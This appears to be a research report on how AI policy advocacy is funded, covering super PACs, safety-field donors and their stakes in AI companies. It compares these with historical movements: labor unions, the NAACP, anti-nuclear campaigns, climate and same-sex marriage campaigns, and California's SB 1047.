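Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports candidates who want light, uniform federal rules for AI. Its donors are easier to identify. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025. These gifts total $50 million, and the main super PAC's filing for that period showed $50.3 million in all. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway gave to the network's partisan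 affiliates.

Its effective number of donors is therefore between two and three, depending on whether Andreessen and Horowitz count as one. That is close to the figure for the whole AI safety field, so both sides depend heavily on a few rich people.

The network claimed to have raised $125 million, much more than it had received, partly because it counted pledges. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he would not give the second $25 million. He wrote that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", in a message quoted in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. Meta, which pledged $65 million to its own super PACs, took back $25 million in July and August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Leading the Future still had enough cash to continue,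 with $34 million in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future also hides part of its finances, mostly on the spending side. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that seeks stricter campaign finance rules, filed a Federal Election Commission complaint about Leading the Future's two partisan affiliates. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each affiliate sent over 90 percent of its spending to a pair of Delaware companies that registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses. If so, the public can see who paid for the advertising but not who produced it. Leading the Future also gave $500,000 to Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that can accept money from others without naming them.

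By October 20, groups that favor stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on federal races and Leading the Future's network about $34 million, according to CNBC. In spring, Transformer had suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger" because Anthropic's money could not go into campaigns. Public First's side had since outspent its main opponent in federal races, although CNBC's count seems to include some safety groups outside Public First's network. The count also omits Meta's spending on state races.

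The table below brings the main sources together. The amounts for Longview, the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and Tallinn come from the funder bulletin.

| Donor | Amount | Period | Main recipients | Mostly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million; over $1 billion expected | 2025; 2026 | Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI | Research and training |
| Clients and funds of Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million; about $350 million expected | 2025; 2026 | Not broken down | Not broken down |
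| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million expected | 2026 | Projects on biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety | Research |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million; $100 million planned | 2025; 2026 | Projects on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | Research |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 2025 | 89 grantees | Research and advocacy |
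| Vitalik Buterin | About $665 million | 2021 | Future of Life Institute | Research and advocacy |
| Anthropic | $40 million | 2026 | Public First Action | Advocacy outside elections |
| Amodei and other Anthropic staff | About $3.15 million | To September 2026 | Public First super PAC | Elections |
| Unnamed donors | At least $5.5 million | To spring 2026 | Public First's three super PACs | Elections |
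| The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz | $50 million | To the end of 2025 | Leading the Future | Elections, for lighter regulation |

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Many of these donors have a financial interest in the companies they worry about, and some did from the start. According to Campos and Schiff, Peter Thiel, the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met DeepMind's founders through Eliezer Yudkowsky and became the company's first investor. Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round.

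Moskovitz invested in the same round. He reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, so any profit should go to charity, but the value of the nonprofit's assets still depends on Anthropic. His grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's leader at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

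Anthropic's staff have the most direct stake, because shares make up much of their wealth. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs. Coefficient says it is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money but doesn't say where it expects the money to come from. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. One percent of either company is worth about $10 billion, roughly ten times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. If Anthropic's founders and staff give even a small part of their shares to AI safety, they could replace Moskovitz and Tuna as the field's main donors.

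A stake in Anthropic could bias a donor against a pause without biasing them against regulation in general. Rules that burden small competitors could make Anthropic more valuable, while a pause would probably make every leading AI company less valuable. A stake doesn't reveal what a donor will support, though, so it matters which policies they pay for. Tallinn, for example, is interested in speed limits and off-switches even though they conflict with his financial interests as an investor.

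These stakes also expose the field to a risk like the one FTX posed. A crash in the value of AI companies would reduce the wealth of many donors at once, even if the field has more of them by then.

### Why grassroots groups get so little

No funder reports how much it gives to grassroots groups as a category. If ten of them had each received a grant of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average size in 2025, about $390,000, the total would have been $3.9 million, or 0.7 percent of what the funders in the bulletin gave that year. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was about 40 times that total. Ten such grants is probably a generous guess, given PauseAI's small budget, but it leaves out the Future of Life Institute's grants. Kairos, which trains people for careers in AI safety, raised $50 million, according to a post title listed on EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* in September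 2026.

Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, has said that Open Philanthropy gave her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win. She also denied that her group was struggling to raise money, given its stage. It had received grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, and she thought it had more varied funding and more control over its own mission than most effective altruist charities.

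Shortly after the 2024 election, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, explained more generally why it turned down funding requests, though he did not discuss PauseAI. He said that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, rejected the vast majority of requests, and that most of the outside guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. It often thought a project was good but a better fit for another donor. He said some groups would have more impact with money from funders who had never had ties to AI companies. Because he and his colleagues were unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them, most of their AI funding had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, and less to advocacy for particular policies.

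Muehlhauser also pointed out that several grantees regularly criticized the leading AI companies, and that some advocated policies that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. This is good evidence against the broad charge that Open Philanthropy protected the industry, but weaker evidence against Elmore's narrower charge. A group can criticize AI companies and call for strict rules without asking them to stop, and Anthropic itself supports some regulation. But a funder that prefers research to advocacy would probably turn away a protest group even if the funder had no connection to Anthropic. PauseAI US would get no grant under either explanation, so the refusal doesn't show which one is right.

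A fairer test would be which of these Coefficient funds: professional organizations that want a pause, or grassroots groups with milder demands. If it funded only the professional organizations, it would probably be objecting to grassroots organizing rather than to the threat to Anthropic.

Muehlhauser conceded that donors' preferences had some effect. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. Muehlhauser said that his team recommended such projects to other donors, and that a lack of promising proposals limited this work more than a lack of money did. A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that projects it disliked would therefore rarely find another backer. Muehlhauser disputed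 that figure, particularly for his own team.

The penalty tax on private foundations' lobbying explains only a little of the caution about advocacy. A foundation such as Good Ventures can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. A public charity that organizes marches and lobbies a little could therefore accept such grants.

### What the records cannot show

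Grant databases list only the proposals that funders accepted, so nobody outside Coefficient can check how many grassroots groups applied, what they asked for or how their proposals compared with the successful ones. The databases also omit groups that never formed because their would-be founders expected a refusal.

Federal election filings omit donors to 501(c)(4)s and most spending on state elections, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. Donor disclosures can also lag behind spending, because super PACs report large expenditures within a day or two but often report their donors only every three months. At one point, Citation Needed, a site that tracks political money, listed $5.1 million raised and $7.4 million spent for Public First's super PACs. Some contributions may not have been due for disclosure yet, so the gap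 does not prove that anyone hid a donor.

Even exact totals would not show how much money goes to research and how much to advocacy. A general grant to an institute may pay for a technical paper, a meeting with a senator's staff and the rent. Commitments also differ from payments, because a three-year grant counts in full as a commitment in the year the funder approves it.

Money from members is the hardest to trace. The full federal tax return for nonprofits lists membership dues separately, so in principle anyone can look up how much a large group collects from its members. Smaller groups may file a shorter form, and those that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can submit an electronic postcard that doesn't break down their income. The tax records are therefore least detailed for the groups most likely to be grassroots.

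## Historical records: how labor, civil-rights and anti-nuclear groups were funded

Labor unions report their finances more fully than most advocacy groups do. Large American unions must file yearly accounts with the Department of Labor that list their dues income and number of members. Dues pay for most of their work. Unions usually collect them through payroll deduction, which they call the checkoff. The worker signs an authorization, and the employer sends the dues from the worker's pay to the union. A 1947 law requires the signature and guarantees the worker a chance to cancel at least once a year. Union members who forget about their dues therefore keep paying, whereas people who forget to renew with an advocacy group usually drop out.

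### The United Auto Workers' strike fund

Most hourly members of the United Auto Workers (UAW) pay two and a half hours' wages a month in dues. Before the union's 2023 strike, the best-paid assembly workers made about $32 an hour, according to The Conversation's *What are strike funds?* (2023). They therefore paid about $80 a month in dues, or $960 a year, which is 19 times what each member of Group B paid in the worked example.

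Part of the dues goes into a fund that supports striking members. UAW's *Questions about Strike Pay* (2023), a July letter from the union's president to local unions, put the fund at around $825 million and strike pay at $500 a week. The union had 146,000 members at General Motors, Ford and Stellantis. Paying all of them would have cost $73 million a week, so the fund would have lasted a little over 11 weeks. Analysts at Evercore ISI, cited by Axios (2023), estimated 12. Both estimates would be slightly lower if the fund also had to cover strikers' benefits, and slightly higher if other UAW members kept paying dues into it. In 2019, when members struck General Motors for 40 days, the union spent $81 million on strike benefits, but the fund shrank by only $28 million because dues and investment returns kept coming in.

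That 2019 figure comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2023), a Trotskyist outlet hostile to the union's leaders, which used it to argue that the union could afford to call everyone out at once. The leaders instead started with one plant at each company and added more over six weeks, partly to make the fund last, according to WNYC's *Why the UAW strike could last a long time* (2023). The first 13,000 or so strikers cost about $6.5 million a week, and at that rate the fund could have lasted more than two years.

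The companies settled in late October. The deals raised wages by 25 percent over four and a half years. They also included a $5,000 bonus and about $100 for each day on strike, according to Wayne State University's *UAW deals would pay workers who were on strike, laid-off*. The fund helped the union win these terms, as did the companies' high profits and a shortage of workers. The companies knew how long the union could hold out, and no donor could shorten that time by withdrawing support. Members also lost income during the strike, because strike pay came to only 25 to 60 percent of their usual compensation.

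Olson's theory implies that few autoworkers would pay dues unless they had to. Michigan, where many of them work, banned compulsory dues at the time of the strike, but most appear to have paid anyway. They had reasons to pay that a supporter of an AI treaty lacks, such as a contract that covered their own wages and coworkers who would notice if they stopped paying.

Dues did not guarantee that members controlled the United Auto Workers (UAW). Two former UAW presidents went to prison for conspiring to embezzle the union's money. Members then voted to elect their top officers directly, and in 2023 they chose a new president, Shawn Fain, though only a small fraction of eligible members voted. Convention delegates had set minimum strike pay at $400 a week, and the union's executive board raised it to $500. Members could therefore change how their leaders spent the money, but for years this did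 not prevent corruption.

### When donors paid for strikes

Unions have also taken money from rich outsiders. In 1920 an American named Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept the money and give it to a board of left-wing activists. The board was named the American Fund for Public Service, but most people called it the Garland Fund. Its money grew to nearly $2 million in the stock boom of the 1920s. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (John Fabian Witt, 2022) describes how the board spent it.

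The Garland Fund made its first award in August 1922, to striking coal miners in western Pennsylvania. It later spent heavily on strikes that failed, including textile strikes in Passaic, New Jersey, in 1926 and Gastonia, North Carolina, in 1929. Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, concluded that its direct support for union organizing had "been entirely unsuccessful". American union membership fell by a fifth in the early 1920s and kept falling for a decade. The Fund's grants did not make up for the lack of members, though the strikes might have failed with any amount of money because employers and courts were hostile to unions.

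The Fund's spending on ideas may have had more effect. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, argues that the Fund supported the lawyers, economists and labor educators who worked out how collective bargaining should work, and that some of them later influenced the Wagner Act of 1935. The act gave most private-sector workers a legal right to unionize, and union membership then grew by millions. If Witt is right, American unions owe part of their dues-paying base to donor-funded policy work, and the usual contrast between member-funded labor and elite-funded advocacy is oversimplified.

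### The NAACP's members and the Garland grant

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, drew most of its early money from members, though its mass membership came later. It had about 50,000 members in 1940 and, by a common count, about 450,000 in 1946. Minimum dues were then $1 a year, which would have brought in about $450,000 for the national office and the branches to share. In the late 1940s the NAACP doubled the minimum to $2, and by 1950 membership had fallen to about 150,000. The war had also ended and suspicion of left-wing groups had grown, so the higher dues may not explain the whole drop. On these figures, dues income fell by about a third, to $300,000. Membership recovered to around half a million in the early 1960s.

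In 1930, when the NAACP was far smaller and short of money, the Garland Fund promised it $100,000, more than it had ever received from one donor. Francis's 2019 article *The Price of Civil Rights*, which introduced the idea of movement capture, argues that the Fund used this grant to move the NAACP from fighting lynching to fighting segregated schools.

As part of her evidence, Francis read the minutes of the NAACP national board's monthly meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted mentions of racial violence, labor, education and voting. Racial violence got the most attention every year until 1931, and then education rose sharply.

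The rest comes from the archives of both organizations. At first Garland forbade his directors to control the groups they funded. The Fund's first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, paid for publicity against lynching and helped promote a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House but died in the Senate. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP and was the Fund's only Black director, sent the Fund five recommendations. The first was more money for the campaign against lynching, and the last was help in winning Black schools a fair share of public money.

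In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and began to design projects themselves. A committee of Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett proposed spending about $300,000 on equal rights for Black Americans, including $10,000 for fighting lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The version the board approved in 1930, by six votes to five, promised $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, but no separate money for fighting lynching.

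Walter White, who was about to succeed Johnson at the NAACP, delayed sending Ernst the figures for this plan. When Ernst complained, White asked him to say exactly what he wanted and promised, "I will give you what you want." He sent a draft and said he had "no pride of authorship." Francis interprets these letters as resistance by a man who was in no position to refuse. After the Fund made the grant, a joint committee of three Fund representatives and two from the NAACP oversaw the money.

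The letters are good evidence that Ernst influenced the plan, but weaker evidence that White opposed the work on schools. His stated complaint was that Ernst's wishes were hazy, and grant applicants write such things about projects they like. The exclusive focus on schools came later. Johnson himself proposed in June 1930 that the first lawsuits should attack unequal school funding. After the stock market crash cut the value of its assets, the Fund approved only $10,000 for the work. In 1934 Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, decided $10,000 was too little for cases on both schools and transport, and chose schools.

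### What historians reply to Francis

Witt is Francis's main critic, though he agrees that critics of the Fund have a point and that reformers who work through existing institutions compromise themselves. He replies in part that the sums were small. The Fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000, and the litigation used only 3 percent of what it spent over two decades. The 3 percent doesn't answer Francis, because a grant that is trivial to a donor can be enormous to the group that receives it. The $30,000 is a better reply, because the NAACP and its lawyers pursued the school cases for about two decades after the Fund's money ran out, until the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Either the leaders had come to believe in the strategy or, as Francis would argue, the grant had committed them to it by determining which lawyers they hired and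 which cases they began.

Another reply is that the idea of working on schools came from the NAACP. In 1924 the NAACP's W. E. B. Du Bois applied to the Fund for money to study unequal schooling in the South. That same year, Johnson told the Fund that better schools would help Black workers take their place in industry. According to Dan Ernst's summary of their published debate, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), Witt thinks the NAACP's leaders quietly turned the Fund's resources to an agenda they already had.

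The Fund's preferences fit neither account perfectly. Francis points out that education was one of the Fund's two favorite causes, but it mostly paid for workers' education, such as labor colleges, which has little to do with desegregating public schools. Many directors distrusted courts, Baldwin criticized the legal focus of the 1930 plan, and Garland thought the gifts to the NAACP weren't radical enough. If the Fund was imposing its wishes, they were the wishes of Ernst and a bare majority of the board more than Garland's.

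Finally, Francis acknowledges that the NAACP kept lobbying Congress about lynching, though she says the school cases took most of its resources. White made an anti-lynching law his main legislative cause in the 1930s. The House passed another bill in 1937, but Southern senators killed it with a filibuster. NAACP leaders also believed their earlier campaign had sharply reduced lynchings, which would have been a reason to discuss the subject less, regardless of who funded them.

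The evidence therefore supports Francis's claim that the Fund's money changed which of the NAACP's plans got funded first. It is much less clear that the money changed what the leaders believed the organization should do. Members had little say either way, because branches elected their own officers while national leaders negotiated the grant. In 1940 the NAACP moved its lawyers into a separate Legal Defense Fund for tax reasons, so members did not run the organization that won *Brown*.

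### Whether foundation money followed protest in the 1960s

Jenkins and Eckert, whose 1986 study introduced the idea of channeling, tested whether foundations had created the civil-rights movement, tamed it or merely reacted to it. They compared foundation grants to Black organizations from 1953 to 1980 with counts of protests and other actions reported in newspapers. They found that Black churches, colleges and local groups had started the protests, and that most of the foundation money came afterwards. It went disproportionately to professional organizations that relied on lawsuits and lobbying. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the grants had made the movement more professional but had not given it new goals, and did not think the grants alone explained the decline in protest.

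Jenkins reached a similar conclusion with Abigail Halcli in a later study of grants from 1953 to 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, which is critical of foundations, quotes them as finding that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism". It also lists exceptions. In 1953 two foundations began paying for voter education at the Highlander center in Tennessee, which trained many organizers of the southern movement. Rosa Parks attended a workshop there a few months before she refused to give up her bus seat in 1955. Those early grants were tiny compared with later funding, so a study of total dollars will give them almost no weight, even if they mattered a great deal.

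In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines asked whether militants frightened donors away from moderate groups. He collected the incomes of the major civil-rights organizations from 1957 to 1970 and separated out money from outside the movement. This money came from individuals, churches, labor unions, foundations, corporations, government and other organizations, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's later book. Haines found that outside income increased as parts of the movement became more radical and riots spread through American cities. The moderate groups gained most, especially the National Urban League. The book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, concludes that radicals helped mainstream organizations succeed.

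His totals can't establish why any donor gave. Government money for job training, for example, would count as outside income even if riots had nothing to do with it. The usual contrast between outside money and members' dues also depends on where one draws the line. A union's gift to a civil-rights group was outside money for the group, but it came from the dues of the union's own members.

The more radical organizations fared worse. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), whose young organizers had led sit-ins and registered voters in Mississippi, lived mainly on gifts from sympathetic northerners and had no large dues-paying membership to fall back on. Donations dropped after 1965 as it turned to Black Power, and by the early 1970s it had effectively ceased to exist. Police repression and internal quarrels also contributed to its decline.

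SNCC's earlier history suggests that foundation money does not always make activists more moderate. From 1962, with the Kennedy administration's encouragement, foundations spent about $870,000 on the Voter Education Project, which helped register nearly 700,000 Black southerners in a little over two years. Officials hoped that registration would provoke less conflict than the Freedom Rides, in which activists had challenged segregation on interstate buses. SNCC took some of the money, met extreme violence in Mississippi, and became more radical.

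The Ford Foundation went further and funded a militant group directly. In the postwar years it had four times the assets of the next largest U.S. foundation, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. In 1967 it gave $175,000 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which had embraced Black Power. Part of the money paid for voter registration before Carl Stokes was elected the city's first Black mayor. Francis cites Robert Allen's 1969 argument that Ford was taming CORE. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* quotes the historian Karen Ferguson's view that the liberal establishment wanted "to domesticate black power".

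Congress thought the Ford Foundation was meddling in elections, and in 1969 restricted foundation grants for voter registration and introduced a penalty tax on private foundations' lobbying.

### Anti-nuclear campaigns in Britain and the United States

Unions and civil-rights groups asked people to pay for something that would improve their own lives fairly soon. The campaigns against nuclear weapons are closer to AI safety advocacy, since they asked people to act against a catastrophe that had not happened. The British campaign gained a large paying membership, while the American one combined local groups with foundation grants.

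Prominent people such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist J. B. Priestley founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in 1958. They expected to influence the Labour Party through their contacts rather than a mass membership, but tens of thousands of people turned up to CND's marches. Labour's conference voted in 1960 for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, then reversed itself a year later. Public interest collapsed after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop most nuclear tests. CND set up a formal national membership in the mid-1960s, but had only a few thousand members for most of the 1970s.

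In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to put American cruise missiles in Britain and other European countries. National membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) rose from about 4,000 that year to about 100,000 in the mid-1980s, and many more people belonged only to local groups. They funded the campaign through subscriptions and donations and by buying its badges and publications. Charitable trusts could not easily help, because English law does not treat a body with political aims as a charity. CND's annual conference decided policy and elected the leaders.

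CND did not get most of what it wanted. The Conservatives, who supported the missiles, won the 1983 election easily, and the first missiles arrived that November. Britain also went ahead with its new Trident nuclear submarines. Labour adopted CND's position for most of the 1980s but lost two elections while holding it and dropped it in 1989.

The American campaign for a Nuclear Weapons Freeze began in 1980, when the defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Volunteers in western Massachusetts put the proposal on the ballot that November and won. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze in March 1982, and later that year voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote.

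Local groups raised much of their own money. The national office in St. Louis and the larger state campaigns relied more on foundations and rich sympathizers, such as Harold Willens, the businessman who led the California initiative. The Freeze had no large dues-paying national membership. State and local groups sent delegates to a yearly national conference, which decided strategy. Millions of supporters voted yes, but the national office had no way to ask most of them for anything else.

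The freeze campaign nevertheless got further in Congress than CND did in Parliament. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was non-binding, and the House approved money for the new MX nuclear missile later the same month. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

Press attention moved on from the nuclear freeze campaign. Foundations were putting more money into arms control as large ones such as Carnegie and MacArthur entered the field, but most of it went to universities and research institutes. The national campaign ran short of money and merged in 1987 with SANE, an older peace group that had recruited well over 100,000 members, many of them by knocking on doors. The political scientist David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), blames the decline mainly on politics.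 Members of Congress had adopted a weaker version of the freeze, and Reagan's return to arms talks made the issue feel less urgent.

CND shrank too, from about 60,000 national members in 1990 to roughly half that ten years later. But it kept its name, its conference and enough subscribers to pay a small staff, as it had in the 1970s, and it still exists. SANE survived its own period of low support in much the same way, on a small membership. Paying members seem to have helped these groups last until public interest returned, although they did not prevent the losses.

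The treaty that removed the cruise missiles was signed in 1987. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movements on both sides of the Atlantic much of the credit, while others give it to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty doesn't show which way of funding a movement works better, because both movements wanted it and both were declining by the time it was signed.

### The cases compared

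| Group | Main source of money | Members | What members controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW, 2023 | Dues | 146,000 at the three companies | Officers, convention delegates, approval of contracts | Large pay rises |
| Strikes backed by the Garland Fund, 1920s | Dues and donor grants | Falling across the labor movement | Varied by union | Mostly defeats |
| NAACP, 1940s | Dues | About 450,000 at the 1946 peak | Branch officers, with less say over national strategy | Survived, though it lost most of these members by 1950 |
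| School litigation, 1930–1954 | Garland Fund at first, then other gifts and NAACP funds | None of its own | Very little | Victory in *Brown* |
| SNCC, 1960s | Northern donors, some foundation money | Few formal members | Organizers made the decisions | Helped win voting rights, then collapsed |
| CND, 1980s | Subscriptions, donations and sales | About 100,000 nationally at the peak | Policy and leaders, through the conference | Missiles arrived; the group survived |
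| Nuclear Freeze, 1980–1987 | Local fundraising, foundations, rich donors | No large national membership | Strategy, through delegates from local groups | Ballot and House victories, no freeze; merged |

The school litigation refutes the claim that nobody wins without members, and CND refutes the claim that a large membership always wins. But seven cases can't show how much more often groups with members win. They are also not a fair sample, because historians write about famous movements. The cases overlap too, since the NAACP appears twice and the same fund paid for the strikes and the lawsuits.

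The differences in outcome have other plausible causes. The UAW could stop production, which CND could not have done with any number of subscribers. The school lawyers needed to persuade nine justices, while the Freeze needed a president's signature and Soviet agreement. A campaign for a law or treaty on AI would be more like the Freeze than like the UAW or the school lawyers.

Timing may matter more to AI safety than anything in the table. CND grew from a few thousand members in 1975 to about 100,000 in 1984, though its arguments were much the same. In between, governments had announced which missiles they would deploy and where.

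## Case studies: campaigns that won or lost without members of their own

Donors can pay for a whole campaign, from the polling to the lobbyists, without anyone recruiting members. Two American campaigns outside AI had coordinated donors of this kind. Environmental groups failed to pass a climate law in 2010, while advocates of same-sex marriage won it in every state in 2015.

### The climate bill of 2010

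A cap-and-trade law limits total greenhouse gas emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Senate Democrats gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

The plan came largely from the US Climate Action Partnership, in which environmental groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund worked with companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy. The partners expected Congress to accept a bargain they had already struck. To win votes, the House bill's sponsors agreed to give away about 85 percent of the permits at first, many of them to utilities and industry. Foundations paid for much of the environmental groups' work. Some of the groups also had hundreds of thousands of members, but most members did little more than send a yearly check.

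Theda Skocpol, whose earlier work criticized staff-led advocacy, argued in her report on the failure, *Naming the Problem* (2013), that the partnership had bargained in Washington while its opponents organized in the states. Republican voters began to doubt climate science around 2007, as conservative think tanks and media attacked it. By 2009, Tea Party activists were threatening to unseat Republicans who compromised. John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills himself, backed away from it while facing a primary challenger from the right. Environmental groups had nobody in most states who could push back.

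Skocpol compared this with the campaign for Obama's health care law, which passed in 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had organizers in more than 40 states who kept pressing wavering Democrats after negotiations in Washington stalled. The coalition also depended on a large donor, the Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that gave it more than $25 million. But it spent its money through organizations that already had active members.

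There are several other explanations for the climate bill's failure. Unemployment was near 10 percent, and opponents called the bill an energy tax. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats had only 59 after January 2010 and several of them came from coal or oil states. The climate blogger Joseph Romm replied to Skocpol that Obama deserved more of the blame because he had put health care first and done little for the climate bill. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated that corporate lobbying for and against the bill lowered its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

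The health care comparison is weaker than it looks, because Democrats could pass that law without any Republican votes but could not pass cap-and-trade that way. Skocpol would answer that this is why the climate campaign needed people in coal states. She may be right, but no campaign tried it. She also proposed returning the permit revenue to households as a dividend, so that voters would have something to defend. Canada later did roughly this with its carbon charge, but its government scrapped the consumer charge in 2025 after it became unpopular.

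### Same-sex marriage

The donors who funded the campaign for same-sex marriage were unusually well organized. In 2004 several foundations set up a pooled fund, the Civil Marriage Collaborative, to decide together which states to support. According to the Proteus Fund, which hosted it, the collaborative and its member foundations spent $153 million over eleven years. Freedom to Marry, the national group that the lawyer Evan Wolfson founded in 2003, had no voting members and closed soon after the campaign won.

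Much of the money went to state groups, which did have local volunteers. In Massachusetts, the advocacy group MassEquality helped protect same-sex marriage, which the state's highest court had legalized in 2003. Opponents tried to reverse the decision with a constitutional amendment, which needed the support of 50 of the 200 legislators in two successive sessions. It got 62 votes in January 2007 but only 45 in June, so it failed. Between the votes, MassEquality had arranged for gay couples and their families to visit their own legislators. New legislators and pressure from a new governor also changed some votes.

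In Maine, voters repealed a same-sex marriage law in 2009, by about 53 percent to 47. Advocates then spent three years talking to voters, often on their doorsteps, and won a second referendum in 2012 by a similar margin. They also heavily outspent their opponents, and the second vote was held alongside a presidential election, when more young people vote.

The best-known evidence that such conversations changed minds turned out to be false. In 2014 *Science* published an experiment by Michael LaCour and Donald Green in which gay canvassers seemed to produce lasting support for same-sex marriage. Other researchers found that the data looked fabricated, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2015. Two of those researchers, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then ran a real experiment in Miami and found that a ten-minute conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three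 months. This makes the marriage campaigners' method plausible, but it doesn't show how many votes the method won them.

Opinion was also changing in places where nobody canvassed. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 60 percent in 2015. The legal historian Michael Klarman, in *From the Closet to the Altar* (2012), attributes most of the change to gay people coming out to family and friends and to younger generations replacing older ones. Judges then legalized same-sex marriage in most states, and in 2015 the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide by five votes to four.

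Local organizing therefore mattered most where legislators or voters had the final say. Donors made more of it possible, but they could not have supplied the people who did it. Legislators in almost every district could meet gay constituents whose marriages were at stake, while AI safety advocates have few constituents with such a direct personal stake.

### California's SB 1047

The AI safety field's first big legislative fight took place in California in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if their negligence led to a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

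The bill's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the Economic Security Project's advocacy arm, and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Only Encode Justice had much of a grassroots presence, and it was small. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, more than 100 Hollywood figures, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies sent letters of support. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress.

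The legislature passed SB 1047 easily. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their use. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received fewer than 50. California legislators had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

A mass membership might not have saved the bill. That same month, Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, as he had vetoed an earlier version. The Teamsters union wanted that bill badly and had members whose jobs depended on it, some of whom had rallied at the Capitol for the earlier version. Newsom did sign two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted, which restricted the use of digital copies of performers, and he signed them at the union's headquarters, but they placed little burden on the big AI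 companies. In that session, how strongly the industry objected seems to have mattered more than how many members a group had.

SB 1047's sponsors also got part of what they wanted a year later. In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require audits or create special liability for disasters. An elite campaign therefore produced a law, though one that Anthropic, a leading AI company, endorsed.

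### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It would have blocked SB 53 and every bill like it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

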